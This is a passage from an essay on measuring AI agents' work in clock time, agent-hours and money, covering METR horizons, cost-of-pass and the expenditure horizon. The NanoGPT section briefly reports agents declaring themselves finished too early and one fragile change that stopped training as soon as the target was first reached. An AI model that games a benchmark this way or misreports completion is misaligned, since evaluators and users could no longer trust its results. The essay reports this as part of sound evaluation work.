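Clock time is harder to interpret when many agents work at once. If a thousand copies of an agent each spend three minutes on a different maths problem, they finish in three minutes of clock time but use 50 agent-hours, which is the number of agents multiplied by the hours each one runs. This problem already arises in ordinary software work. METR reported in February 2026 that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task. If four agents working in parallel each finish one task in an hour, the time per task is an hour when each task is timed separately, but 15 minutes when the hour is divided by the number of tasks.

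The largest public example is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which OpenAI's agents solved in September 2026 by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds from a smooth start. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

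That figure is a maximum for the group of agents that found the proof, because many of them probably did not work on the problem for the whole 88 hours. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the 88 hours are counted from the launch of the first agents, when the company was trying several famous problems at once. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes only after seeing that result. If the Euler agents started at the beginning, the agents that moved had about 38 hours left. Ten thousand agents working for 38 hours would total 380,000 agent-hours, less than half the maximum.

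The 88 hours and the 880,000 agent-hours both depend on how the work was run, so neither is the length of the task. The 88 hours depend on how many agents OpenAI could run and on help from staff, who passed the most useful findings from one group to another and switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. The agent-hours include repeated work and abandoned approaches, so they depend on how efficiently the system divided the problem. The two measures can also give very different comparisons between tasks. The Euler result took a little over half as long as the Navier–Stokes proof by the clock, but it used at most 5,000 agent-hours, 1/176 of the Navier–Stokes maximum.

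METR's chart plots tasks by the time a human expert would need, and nobody has measured that time for the Navier–Stokes problem. The nearest comparison is with Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on related problems. According to Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they had spent almost a year on the work. But they used AI extensively, and their result at that point concerned the Euler equations, so their year doesn't show how long human experts would need for Navier–Stokes.

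The two figures are still useful for other purposes. Agent-hours indicate how much computing capacity the effort occupied. The 88 hours are an upper limit on how long this system took to complete the steps that had to be done in sequence. Adding agents can't shorten those steps, just as faster generation can't shorten a training run, so 20,000 agents would not necessarily have finished in 44 hours.

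### What clock time is good for

Clock time is the right unit when something outside the run sets a deadline. If the shop discovers at 11 pm that tonight's order file will be wrong, an agent that needs 35 minutes can repair the program before midnight, but a programmer who needs two hours can't. The shop needs to know how often the agent finishes within the hour, which an average doesn't show. Even successful runs of the same task take different amounts of time. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Astra received full marks on two attempts at cleaning up a list of film titles. One attempt took 97 seconds and corrected the rows separately, while the other took 40 seconds and corrected them all with one formula.

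Clock time also suits work that includes experiments nobody can speed up. If a project needs four six-hour training runs, and each depends on the result of the one before, it takes at least a day whichever model the agent uses. A forecast of how much agents will speed up research therefore needs to estimate how much of the work is waiting. Human-expert time can hide this waiting, since a person's eight hours on a task may include six hours of watching a program run.

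Finally, clock time determines how long other people have to react. OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September that others had solved Millennium Prize Problems, launched its agents, and had a proof on 5 September. Buckmaster says he learned of OpenAI's effort on 3 September, two days before the proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, commented that a rumour alone can now set off a huge AI effort before the original project has time to develop. Willison sees the same pattern in computer security. Anil Madhavapeddy has pointed out that the rumour of a bug can be enough for someone's agents to find it. For a company that has to fix the bug first, when the attackers succeed matters much more than how many agent-hours they use.

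The same applies to supervising an agent. A person who checks every half hour will see the 35-minute repair in progress at least once, but may miss the 12-minute one. How long agents run unattended in real use is a separate question from how long a test run lasts.

### What to record

A reported run time is hard to reuse without knowing when the timer started and stopped. OpenAI's figure of 88 hours covers the time until the proof was finished. It leaves out another 17 hours spent writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so someone who wants the time to a checked proof would use 105 hours.

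The evaluator should log start and end times for each model call, tool call, requested pause and wait for a person, since totals alone do not show which parts overlapped. The record should also include the number of tokens, the number of agents running at each moment, the time limit and the reason the run ended. Successful and failed runs need separate figures, because otherwise an agent that gives up quickly can look fast. Aggarwal and colleagues also record the hardware and settings and keep a log of every action. The record should include the provider and the date too, since providers can change a model's speed after the test.

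With such a record, a reader can adapt the result to other conditions. The agent that took 35 minutes spent 28 of them generating tokens and seven running tests. If the shop moves it to a provider that generates tokens twice as fast, the manager can estimate a new time of 21 minutes, assuming the agent behaves as before. From the total alone, the manager could conclude only that the run would take between 17.5 and 35 minutes.

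## Pricing the task in money

Money provides a common unit for different kinds of resources. An hour of a programmer's work, a million tokens and an hour on a rented graphics chip all have a price, so a manager can add up the prices and compare the total with a contractor's fee. On the midnight bug, the two agents' bills were $3 and $5, while a programmer who charges $150 an hour would cost $300. The agents' bills cover only tokens, so these figures don't show that the agents are 60 to 100 times cheaper.

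### What to include in the price

Inference, or running the model, is the easiest cost to record because the provider bills for it. Research tasks also need experiments, which can cost much more. In 2026, METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and experiments made up roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs.

The user also pays for failed attempts and for the time someone spends discovering that they failed. A program can test whether the midnight orders now appear in the file, but a person may have to read the new code to see whether it will cause problems elsewhere. If the work is wrong, someone has to fix it or start again.

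The human price should include failed attempts too. METR's baseliners succeeded in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, so a company that paid for every attempt would spend nearly twice the fee for a single attempt to get each success.

### The cost of a success

The simplest way to include failures is to divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues proposed this measure in 2025 and named it cost-of-pass:

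cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

If an agent succeeds half the time, it needs two attempts on average, so a $5 attempt gives a cost-of-pass of $10. Checking adds a second cost to every attempt, whether or not it succeeds:

cost per success = (cost per attempt + cost per check) / success rate

Suppose that the shop pays a programmer $50 to spend 20 minutes checking each repair. The cost per success is then (5 + 50) / 0.5, or $110. Because the check costs ten times as much as the attempt, a cheaper model makes little difference (all figures invented):

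| Change | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| None | $110 |
| The attempt costs 50 cents instead of $5 | $101 |
| The check costs $25 instead of $50 | $60 |
| The agent succeeds 90% of the time instead of 50% | $61 |

The formula assumes that a new attempt at a failed task has the same chance of success as the last one. But repeated attempts at a task usually have the same outcome, as Nguyen and Fithian found. In the extreme case, the agent always completes half of the shop's jobs and never completes the other half. The shop still spends $110 per success across all its jobs, but it can't buy a success on the hard ones at any price. If it tries the agent once on every two-hour job and gives the rejected ones to the programmer, the average price of a completed job is

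5 + 50 + 0.5 × 300 = $205

This is about a third less than the programmer's $300 but nearly twice the formula's $110. In both calculations, the agent is worth trying when its success rate exceeds the combined cost of an attempt and a check, divided by the human price. Here the break-even rate is $55/$300, or about 18%.

If a manager could tell in advance which jobs the agent would complete and sent the others straight to the programmer, the average price would fall to $177.50. Rejected work may also have some value, and if the programmer can repair it for $200, the average price is $155. But if untangling the agent's changes raises the programmer's bill to $400, the average price is $255.

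The shop could also skip the check and accept the occasional bad repair. If a bad repair costs it $2,000 in lost orders and the $50 check would catch every one, the check is worth buying only when the agent fails more than about 2.5% of the time. A gain in reliability from 95% to 98% can therefore save more money than a gain from 40% to 45%, because the shop no longer needs to pay a person to check every job.

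### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

A chart of time horizons doesn't show how much it costs to reach them. In the December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord argues that knowing the cost could change what the trend means. Over the seven years of METR's chart, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency also improved, but the cost of the best performance may still have grown exponentially.

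Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon, measured in hours of human work. If horizons triple every year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same, and agents remain as competitive with people as before. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the best agents become less competitive even as they become more capable. Ord compares this possibility to Formula 1, where engineers show what they can achieve with cars that most people can't afford to drive.

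Ord could not answer the question from METR's total spending, because METR runs its agents until their performance levels off and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to. Ord instead used a chart published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that showed the horizon each model reached at different budgets per task. For people, the curve was close to a straight line, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. The agents' horizons rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

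If H(B) is the horizon that a model reaches with a budget of B dollars per task, Ord's hourly cost is

hourly cost = B / H(B)

The "sweet spot" is the budget at which this ratio is lowest. Doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon below that point and less than doubles it above. Ord also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in the budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that the choice of 1% is somewhat arbitrary. The saturation point is closer than the sweet spot to what METR's headline horizons measure.

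| Model | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Best rate | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

The GPT-5 figures imply budgets of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour horizon. The budget grows about 25-fold while the horizon grows less than threefold.

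Ord found a weak but clear tendency for models with longer horizons to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. If that continued, agents would be too expensive to use when they first reached a given horizon, and forecasters would have to allow time for prices to fall.

The evidence for this tendency is thin. It comes from one chart of a few models, and the prices of the most expensive ones, o3 and GPT-5, were estimated from those of an older model, o1. Ord noticed that OpenAI's models looked surprisingly expensive and suspected their true costs might be several times lower. Some of the curves also turned up sharply at the end because those models gave their answers only then, which made their earlier progress hard to see. Ord considers the data sufficient only to raise the question.

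### The reply: about 3% of the human price

A 2026 reply to Ord reached the opposite conclusion using the costs of individual runs. It multiplied the token counts in METR's public data by each model's price, then divided the result by the human cost of the task to get a cost ratio. For each model, it took the median cost ratio of successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon.

For current frontier models, the median cost ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The bills had grown because the tasks were longer. At 3% of the programmer's $150 an hour, a two-hour task costs $9 rather than $300, and a 40-hour task costs $180 rather than $6,000.

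The reply also asked how quickly horizons would have grown if users had refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of the human price. For this it defined an affordable 50% horizon, the longest task on which

P(success) × P(cost within the cap, given success) ≥ 0.5

The horizon's doubling time since 2024 stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps between 1/4 and 1/32 of the human price. The strictest caps excluded some models, but enough recent ones met them to preserve the trend. At an 80% success rate, the doubling times were 2.8 to 3.1 months.

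The two analyses disagree because the budget in Ord's calculation is the most an agent may spend on any task, not what it spends on a task at its horizon. Suppose an agent may spend up to $20 per task. It completes two-hour tasks for $2 and a few eight-hour tasks for $20, and its fitted 50% horizon is two hours. Lowering the limit to $5 would turn the eight-hour successes into failures and pull the fitted horizon below two hours. The agent therefore needs the $20 limit to reach a two-hour horizon, and Ord's formula gives an hourly cost of $10. But the agent spends only $1 per human hour on two-hour tasks and $2.50 on eight-hour ones.

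The reply found this pattern in the data for GPT-5. The model completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method gave a horizon in that range only at budgets above $10. Above $10, most of the growth in the horizon came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. The method overstated the median cost of a success by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much between models could create a false trend in costs as well as overstate them.

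The reply is the better guide to what a typical successful run costs. Ord's figures can still help someone setting a single spending limit for a mixed set of tasks, because they show how high the limit must be before the measured horizon stops growing.

### What the 3% leaves out

The cost ratio of successful runs is not the cost of getting a success. If a success costs Cₛ, a failure costs C_f and the success rate is q, then

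inference cost per success = Cₛ + C_f × (1 − q) / q

At the 50% horizon, the buyer pays for one failure with every success. A 3% cost ratio therefore becomes 6% if failures cost the same as successes, and 15% if failed runs continue until they cost four times as much. In the reply's analysis, including failed runs changed the median cost little for most models but raised it for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they failed. A median also gives little weight to a few very expensive runs, which the buyer still has to pay for.

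The results with spending caps are less vulnerable to this problem. If a company stops every run at 1/32 of the human price and half the runs succeed within that limit, it spends at most 1/16 of the human price, or about 6%, on inference per success, including failed runs. So the finding that horizons grew almost as fast under the strictest cap is stronger evidence of affordability than the 3% figure.

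Counting only successful runs can also hide a trend. Among tasks that take people the same time, agents may succeed mostly at those that need few tokens. In the reply, cost ratios fell as tasks got longer, and its author thinks this selection probably explains the fall. An agent that completes one eight-hour task in five may be completing the cheapest fifth. For this reason, the author gives more weight to the trend in the ratios than to their level, and notes that the ratios remain well below 1 at the 80% horizon, where agents complete most tasks.

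The ratio uses a newcomer's price for the human work. If a company's own maintainers work 5 to 18 times as fast as a newcomer, as METR's did, and earn the same hourly rate, a cost ratio of 3% would become 15 to 54%, before including the cost of checking the work. METR's tasks are scored automatically, so the data don't show what checking would cost. For the shop's bug, a $50 check is 17% of the programmer's fee and several times the inference cost.

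Cheap inference does not let a company buy success on tasks far beyond an agent's horizon either. Suppose that an attempt costs a fixed fraction c of the human price, and that the chance of success halves with every additional horizon length. For a task of length t and a horizon of h, the cost per success, as a fraction of the human price, is

c × 2^(t/h)

At c = 3%, the agent costs more than a person on tasks longer than about five horizons. Making the model ten times cheaper raises this limit only to about 8.4 horizons. Adding the shop's 17% for checking to the original 3% lowers the limit to about 2.3. The limits are longer if the failure rate falls during a task, as Hamilton found, and shorter if repeated attempts tend to fail together. A longer horizon helps much more than a lower price, because doubling h doubles the length of the tasks an agent can complete for less than a person would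 cost.

### The expenditure horizon

A cost ratio suits tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. Many research problems have no natural end. For example, a researcher can always try to make a program a little faster. For these problems, METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026. It compares how much progress a human and an agent make with the same amount of money.

Let s_A(x) be the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) the human's. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well:

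expenditure horizon = largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

On a graph of score against money, the measure is the budget at which the curves for agents and people cross. It relies on the assumption that agents do better at small budgets and people do better at large ones, a pattern seen in earlier benchmarks of AI research.

METR explains this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent picks the low apples cheaply but can't reach the higher ones, which a person can. Once the low apples are gone, spending more on the agent gains little. This is why someone whose agent beats a human with $1,000 can't double the gain by running it again for another $1,000.

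METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. All entries use the same eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, setting 82 records.

To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors about six of their records. These records took about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, which works out to about 14 hours per 1%. A language model also estimated the effort behind all the records. Its estimates were lower than the contributors' own, and after correcting for this, METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

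METR then gave six models the version of the program that had set record 78, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 each for models and experiments over five days. It also prompted the agents to continue, because they often declared themselves finished too early. Training times vary by chance, so the best of many trials looks better than it is. METR therefore reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

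GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and its final program was about 1.5% faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300, with a final program about 1% faster. At METR's human rate, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%.

Even these gains overstate the value of the work. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' main changes, but rejected two as too fragile, including one that stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target. The acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or improvements of about 0.9% and 0.5%. People would have charged about $2,250 and $1,250 for these. The maintainer described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs",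 but praised some of the ideas, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

### How much the human curve matters

The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the price of human progress, which is hard to estimate. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation beyond the hours assigned to his 18 records. Counting that time would add about 28 hours to each record. METR recalculated the horizons with lower and higher human prices. Dividing each horizon by the price of a 1% gain gives the improvement at which the curves cross.

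| Human price of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 horizon | Gain at crossing | GPT-5.5 horizon | Gain at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold change in the human price changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. At $1,000 per 1%, the human curve is so steep that it overtakes the agents' curves before they have achieved anything substantial, and the two models' ranking reverses. At the higher prices, the curves cross after the agents have almost stopped improving, so the gain barely changes and the horizon grows mainly because human work has become more expensive. An evaluator should therefore publish the gain as well as the horizon.

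The other limits of the measure mostly concern the choice of problem. Progress on the problem has to be fairly smooth, because one that people solve through a single breakthrough after months of failure has no reliable rate of progress. Ideally, no other agent has already found the easy improvements, but at least one of the earlier NanoGPT records was AI-generated. A developer that had trained its model on the contest would get a misleadingly high result. Much research also lacks a single number to optimise.

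METR thinks a better scaffold would reduce the cost of experiments but not change the horizons much, since the agents would still run out of improvements. Agents that know their budget may plan for it, so an agent's progress after the first $500 of an expensive run may understate what it could achieve with a total budget of $500.

### People working with agents

The expenditure horizon compares a person working alone with an agent working alone, but many researchers work with agents. If people use agents only where they help, the two together should do better than either alone, although METR notes evidence that AI assistance can make people less productive.

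METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested a way to study such combinations. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540. The newer model is cheaper for reaching that result only if its tokens and experiments add less than $540 to the cost. Since everyone in the comparison used AI, the time saved measures the newer model's improvement over the older one, not the benefit of using AI over working without it.

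### Other ways to compare costs

The expenditure horizon is a break-even point, so a manager who spends that much on an agent saves nothing. METR's survey of capability measures includes an alternative, the largest saving the agent offers at any budget:

saving = largest value of (human cost of the agent's result − agent's cost)

Suppose that an agent improves a program as follows, and that people charge $2,500 for each 1% (invented figures):

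| Spent on the agent | Improvement | Human price of the same improvement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | 1.1% | $2,750 | $1,750 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $0 |

The expenditure horizon is $3,000, but the manager should choose the $1,000 budget from these three. Beyond $1,000, the next dollar buys more progress from a person than from an AI agent.

METR's survey covers several other measures, which suit different questions:

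| Measure | Question it answers | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | Which agent does best with this much money? | Scores are still rising at that budget |
| Score at the plateau | How well can the agent do? | Scores never level off |
| Cost of a fixed score | Which agent does this job most cheaply? | An agent can't reach the score |
| Gain per doubling of the budget | What would more money buy? | The gain varies along the curve |
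| Human time for the agent's score | How much human work is this result worth? | Nobody has measured the human curve |
| Expenditure horizon | Up to what budget does the agent match people? | The curves never cross or have similar slopes |

Gains per doubling matter because scores often keep rising with the token budget. METR also describes a measure that subtracts the cost of the run from the value of the result, for buyers who can put a value on each point of the score. It needs no human comparison, but its ranking of agents depends on how much each point is worth to the buyer.

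When an agent does better than people at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR points out that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated. An evaluator could instead compare what an agent and a person each cost to reach the same score. If a person needs $2,500 to make a program 1% faster and an agent needs $100, the cost ratio is 4%, and it can keep falling as agents improve. But the ratio may be different for a 10% gain, so the evaluator has to report the score with it.

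### Cheaper scores and larger bills

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues of Epoch AI reported in *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks* (2025) that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen quickly, but at a rate that depends on the task.

Work that models could already do has become cheaper. The cost of the best available performance can rise at the same time, because the newest models take on longer tasks and can use larger budgets. Suppose that the shop's agent repairs the midnight bug for $9, or 3% of the programmer's fee. Later, the same repair costs 90 cents, but a new agent can rebuild the whole ordering system, a 40-hour job, for $180. The price of the repair has fallen tenfold, the largest bill has grown 20-fold, and the new agent still costs 3% of what a programmer would charge for the job.

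The falling cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score limits the delay Ord warned about, though it doesn't refute his argument, which concerns the frontier. Even if o3 cost $350 per human hour, a tenfold annual fall would bring that below the human rate of $120 in about six months. The tenfold rate is only an illustration, and the cost of running agents on long tasks may fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a benchmark score.

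Prices also reflect business decisions. A developer can cut its price to win customers without making the model cheaper to run, or keep the price high because it has no close rival. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, face more competition, so their prices may follow the underlying cost more closely. A forecaster who wants to separate technical progress from changes in profit margins should look at those models first.

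Falling token prices give no reason to expect checking to become cheaper too. If the price of the shop's $5 attempt fell to $0.50, each success would still cost $101. A useful record therefore lists the costs of inference, experiments, checking and repair separately, with the date and the prices used, so that someone can later update the token costs without also reducing the cost of the programmer's time.

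## Converting and extrapolating a trend

A manager who wants to know what AI agents will cost in two years needs a forecast in dollars, but the longest record of progress is measured in human-expert time. To convert one trend into the other, a forecaster needs to know how much agents spend per hour of human work and how quickly that amount is changing. The same method works for tokens, actions and clock time.

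### The conversion formula

Suppose that the frontier agent at date t completes a task of h human hours using this much of some unit:

u = a(t) × h^β

The factor a(t) is the amount the agent uses on a one-hour task, and the exponent β sets how steeply that amount rises with task length. A ten-hour task takes ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task if β is 1, and five times as many if β is 0.7.

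When h is the agent's time horizon, u is its horizon in the other unit. A token horizon, for example, is the number of tokens the agent uses on a task as long as its time horizon. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add:

g_u = β·g_h + g_a

All three rates are in doublings per year. The rate g_h is the growth of the time horizon, and g_a is the growth in the amount agents use on a one-hour task, so g_a is negative if agents are becoming more efficient. Dividing 12 by a doubling time in months gives doublings per year, so a doubling time of 3.6 months is 3.33 doublings, or about tenfold growth, per year.

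The table applies the formula to that rate, with β set to 1. The changes in the left-hand column are assumptions chosen to illustrate the formula.

| Assumed yearly change in the amount used per human hour | g_a | g_u | Horizon in that unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 3.33 | Doubles every 3.6 months |
| Tokens halve | −1 | 2.33 | Doubles every 5.1 months |
| Clock time falls threefold | −1.58 | 1.75 | Doubles every 6.9 months |
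| Cost falls 13-fold | −3.70 | −0.37 | Shrinks about 22% a year |

In the last row, the money horizon shrinks while the agents become more capable. Suppose that this year's best agent has a four-hour horizon and costs $10 per human hour, so a task at its horizon costs $40. Next year's agent has a 40-hour horizon and costs 77 cents per human hour, so a task at its horizon costs $31. Someone who saw only the bills might conclude that agents were doing less. (This money horizon is simply what the agent spends. METR's expenditure horizon compares the agent's progress with a person's.)

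### How the assumptions compare with measurements

The evidence on money supports a very different row of the table. The reply to Ord's essay on costs found that successful runs near the horizon cost about 3% as much as paying a human, and that this ratio did not rise as horizons grew. If the ratio and human wages stay the same, the money horizon grows at the same rate as the time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months.

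A 13-fold fall in cost is plausible only for work that models could already do, whereas a(t) is the cost for the frontier agent. Using the wrong price decline in the formula can give even the wrong direction for the money trend.

For tokens, AISI's power law gives a β between 0.7 and 1. The token horizon doubles every 5.1 months if β is 0.7 and efficiency doesn't change, but also if β is 1 and tokens per human hour halve each year. A forecaster therefore can't determine from the token trend alone whether agents are becoming more efficient. AISI's much steeper rule of thumb implies a β of about 1.7 to 1.9, which would make the token horizon double about every two months.

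To estimate β and g_a separately, an evaluator has to run each model on tasks of many lengths. The slope within one model's results gives β, and the shift between model generations gives g_a. If each model attempts only tasks near its own horizon, newer models always get longer tasks, and no amount of data can separate the two effects. Using only successful runs also biases β downwards, because agents may complete only the long tasks that require the fewest resources.

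METR publishes no trend for clock time, so there is little evidence for the threefold fall. GPT-6 Astra's timings on desktop tasks give a very rough idea of β. Astra took between 90 and 127 seconds, depending on its settings, on tasks that take people about two minutes, and 15 minutes on tasks that take them about 1.6 hours. The human time rose about 50-fold and the agent's time seven- to tenfold, which implies a β of 0.5 to 0.6. With a β of 0.55, the clock horizon would double every six and a half months if agents got no faster, and every four years if they got three times as fast each year. The two sets of tasks come from different benchmarks, and neither benchmark is part of the software trend, so these numbers show only how sensitive the conversion is to β.

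### How efficiency changes the human-time horizon

Human-expert time is a property of the task, but an agent's horizon in human-expert time still depends on how efficiently the agent works. Under a budget of B tokens, the longest task that the agent can afford to finish is

h_B = (B / a(t))^(1/β)

and this limit grows at −g_a/β doublings a year. If β is 1 and agents need half as many tokens each year, the affordable length doubles every year, even if the agents learn to do nothing new.

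An agent's measured horizon is roughly the shorter of two lengths, the longest task it is able to do and the longest task it can finish within the budget. Suppose that an evaluator allows 20 million tokens per task and that agents use 1 million for each hour the task would take a human. The budget then covers tasks of up to 20 hours. The best agent can do tasks of up to five hours, so the budget does not limit it yet. If the agents' ability doubles every 3.6 months and their token efficiency doubles once a year, the two lengths meet after about ten months, at 36 hours. From then on, the measured horizon doubles once a year. The chart shows a sharp slowdown, although the agents' ability is still doubling every 3.6 months.

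To prevent this, the evaluator has to raise the token budget as fast as the token horizon grows. At the table's rate of 2.33 doublings a year, the budget has to grow about fivefold each year. AISI's cyber trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, as one would expect if the smaller budget was limiting the newer models.

### From 40 hours to 2,000

A horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, is 50 times the 40-hour horizon reported in November 2026. Reaching it takes log₂ 50, or about 5.64, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, until mid-2028, and at 7 months per doubling, a little over 39 months, until early 2030.

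The starting point is uncertain too, so the table includes both ends of the rough interval around the 40-hour estimate.

| True horizon now | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 hours | 24.5 | 47.6 |
| 40 hours | 20.3 | 39.5 |
| 220 hours | 11.5 | 22.3 |

The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months but predicted a return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Its author attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used a small part of their computing power, but not once it used a large part. The 3.6-month estimate in November shows no slowdown so far, although a trend line fitted to several years of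 models would be slow to show one. If the fast rate lasts one more year before the slow rate returns, agents will reach 2,000 hours after about 28 months.

A forecast for real work needs a further adjustment. Naam puts benchmark-based horizons at 33 times the horizon OpenAI reports for its own staff's work. That gap is five doublings, so if both horizons grow at the same rate, the horizon on the staff's work reaches any given length 18 months after the benchmark horizon does. If the horizon on real work grows more slowly, as Naam argues, the delay keeps increasing.

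It's also unclear what a 2,000-hour horizon would mean. Cotra points out that if every long project is a bundle of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and others would do it. On the faster trend, the 50% horizon reaches 80 hours in under four months, though reliable success would take longer. Cotra doubts that projects can be fully split up this way, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. The faster trend reaches two months of work (about 350 hours) in 11 months and six months of work (about 1,000 hours) in 17, so even a partial division of labour could bring a six-month project within reach about half a year early.

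### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 was a median, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 13 months before the end of 2026 with a horizon of about five hours, so reaching 15, 24 or 40 hours by then would take a doubling roughly every eight, six or four months, respectively. Her range therefore covered both the long-run trend and most of the evidence that it had sped up.

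The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and it meant that the frontier had covered more than half of the predicted doublings in two and a half months. Cotra also had evidence from outside METR's tasks. Agents had built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into a form a computer can run) and had converted a large game to run on a new system. Each would take a person weeks or months, though all were very precisely specified. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which requires a doubling every three months.

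The November estimate of about 40 hours is at the 80th percentile of her first forecast and well below her second. She may have overcorrected, and some of the February surprise was probably measurement error. When METR made its rough correction for errors in the human times, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to under eight hours. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the model's 80% horizon was close to the existing straight-line trend.

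Cotra had a clearly defined unit, several years of data and a sensible allowance for acceleration, but she could not determine from these which doubling time would hold for the next 12 months. Forecasts in dollars have the same problem, even though nobody disputes the unit. A reader commenting on Lewis's essay, discussed below, observed that if Anthropic's revenue trend is extrapolated, it equals the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

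### Lewis's argument that capability has no equal steps

Forecasters often treat a trend in horizons as a trend in AI capability. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure supports this, because none has equal steps. Exam marks, for example, lack the equal steps of the Celsius scale, where one degree is the same amount of heating at any temperature. Someone who scores six out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but not 50% better, and the gap between them may be larger or smaller than the gap between scores of six and eight.

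Lewis describes two connections that a claim about capability relies on, one between the test score and the skill it measures, and another between that skill and whatever people care about. Loose connections are enough to show which of two models is better, but both have to be nearly exact to show how much better. For instance, running speed helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer.

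Capability isn't necessarily proportional to time horizon, even though every hour is the same length and the scale has a true zero. Lewis tests this with METR's estimates, which rose by 426 minutes, from 293 for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one version update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was a little above the trend and its interval was very wide, but the problem doesn't depend on one model. When a quantity doubles at a steady rate, its growth over any period longer than the doubling time exceeds all its previous growth.

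The same update seems more reasonable on a logarithmic scale, where it is 1.3 doublings, compared with a little over six from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each extra six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in the percentage appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

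Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from the people being timed. Their completion times seem to grow exponentially as a task becomes harder for them:

time taken ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

The time a task takes may grow exponentially with its difficulty. A child who hasn't learned the times tables can work out 7 × 8 in about a minute, while a hard university problem might take an educated adult weeks of study. Psychologists find a similar pattern in how long people take to answer test questions, and the times of METR's baseliners also differ by multiples rather than by a fixed number of minutes. If task time does grow this way, steady gains in an AI model's ability would produce exponential gains in its horizon.

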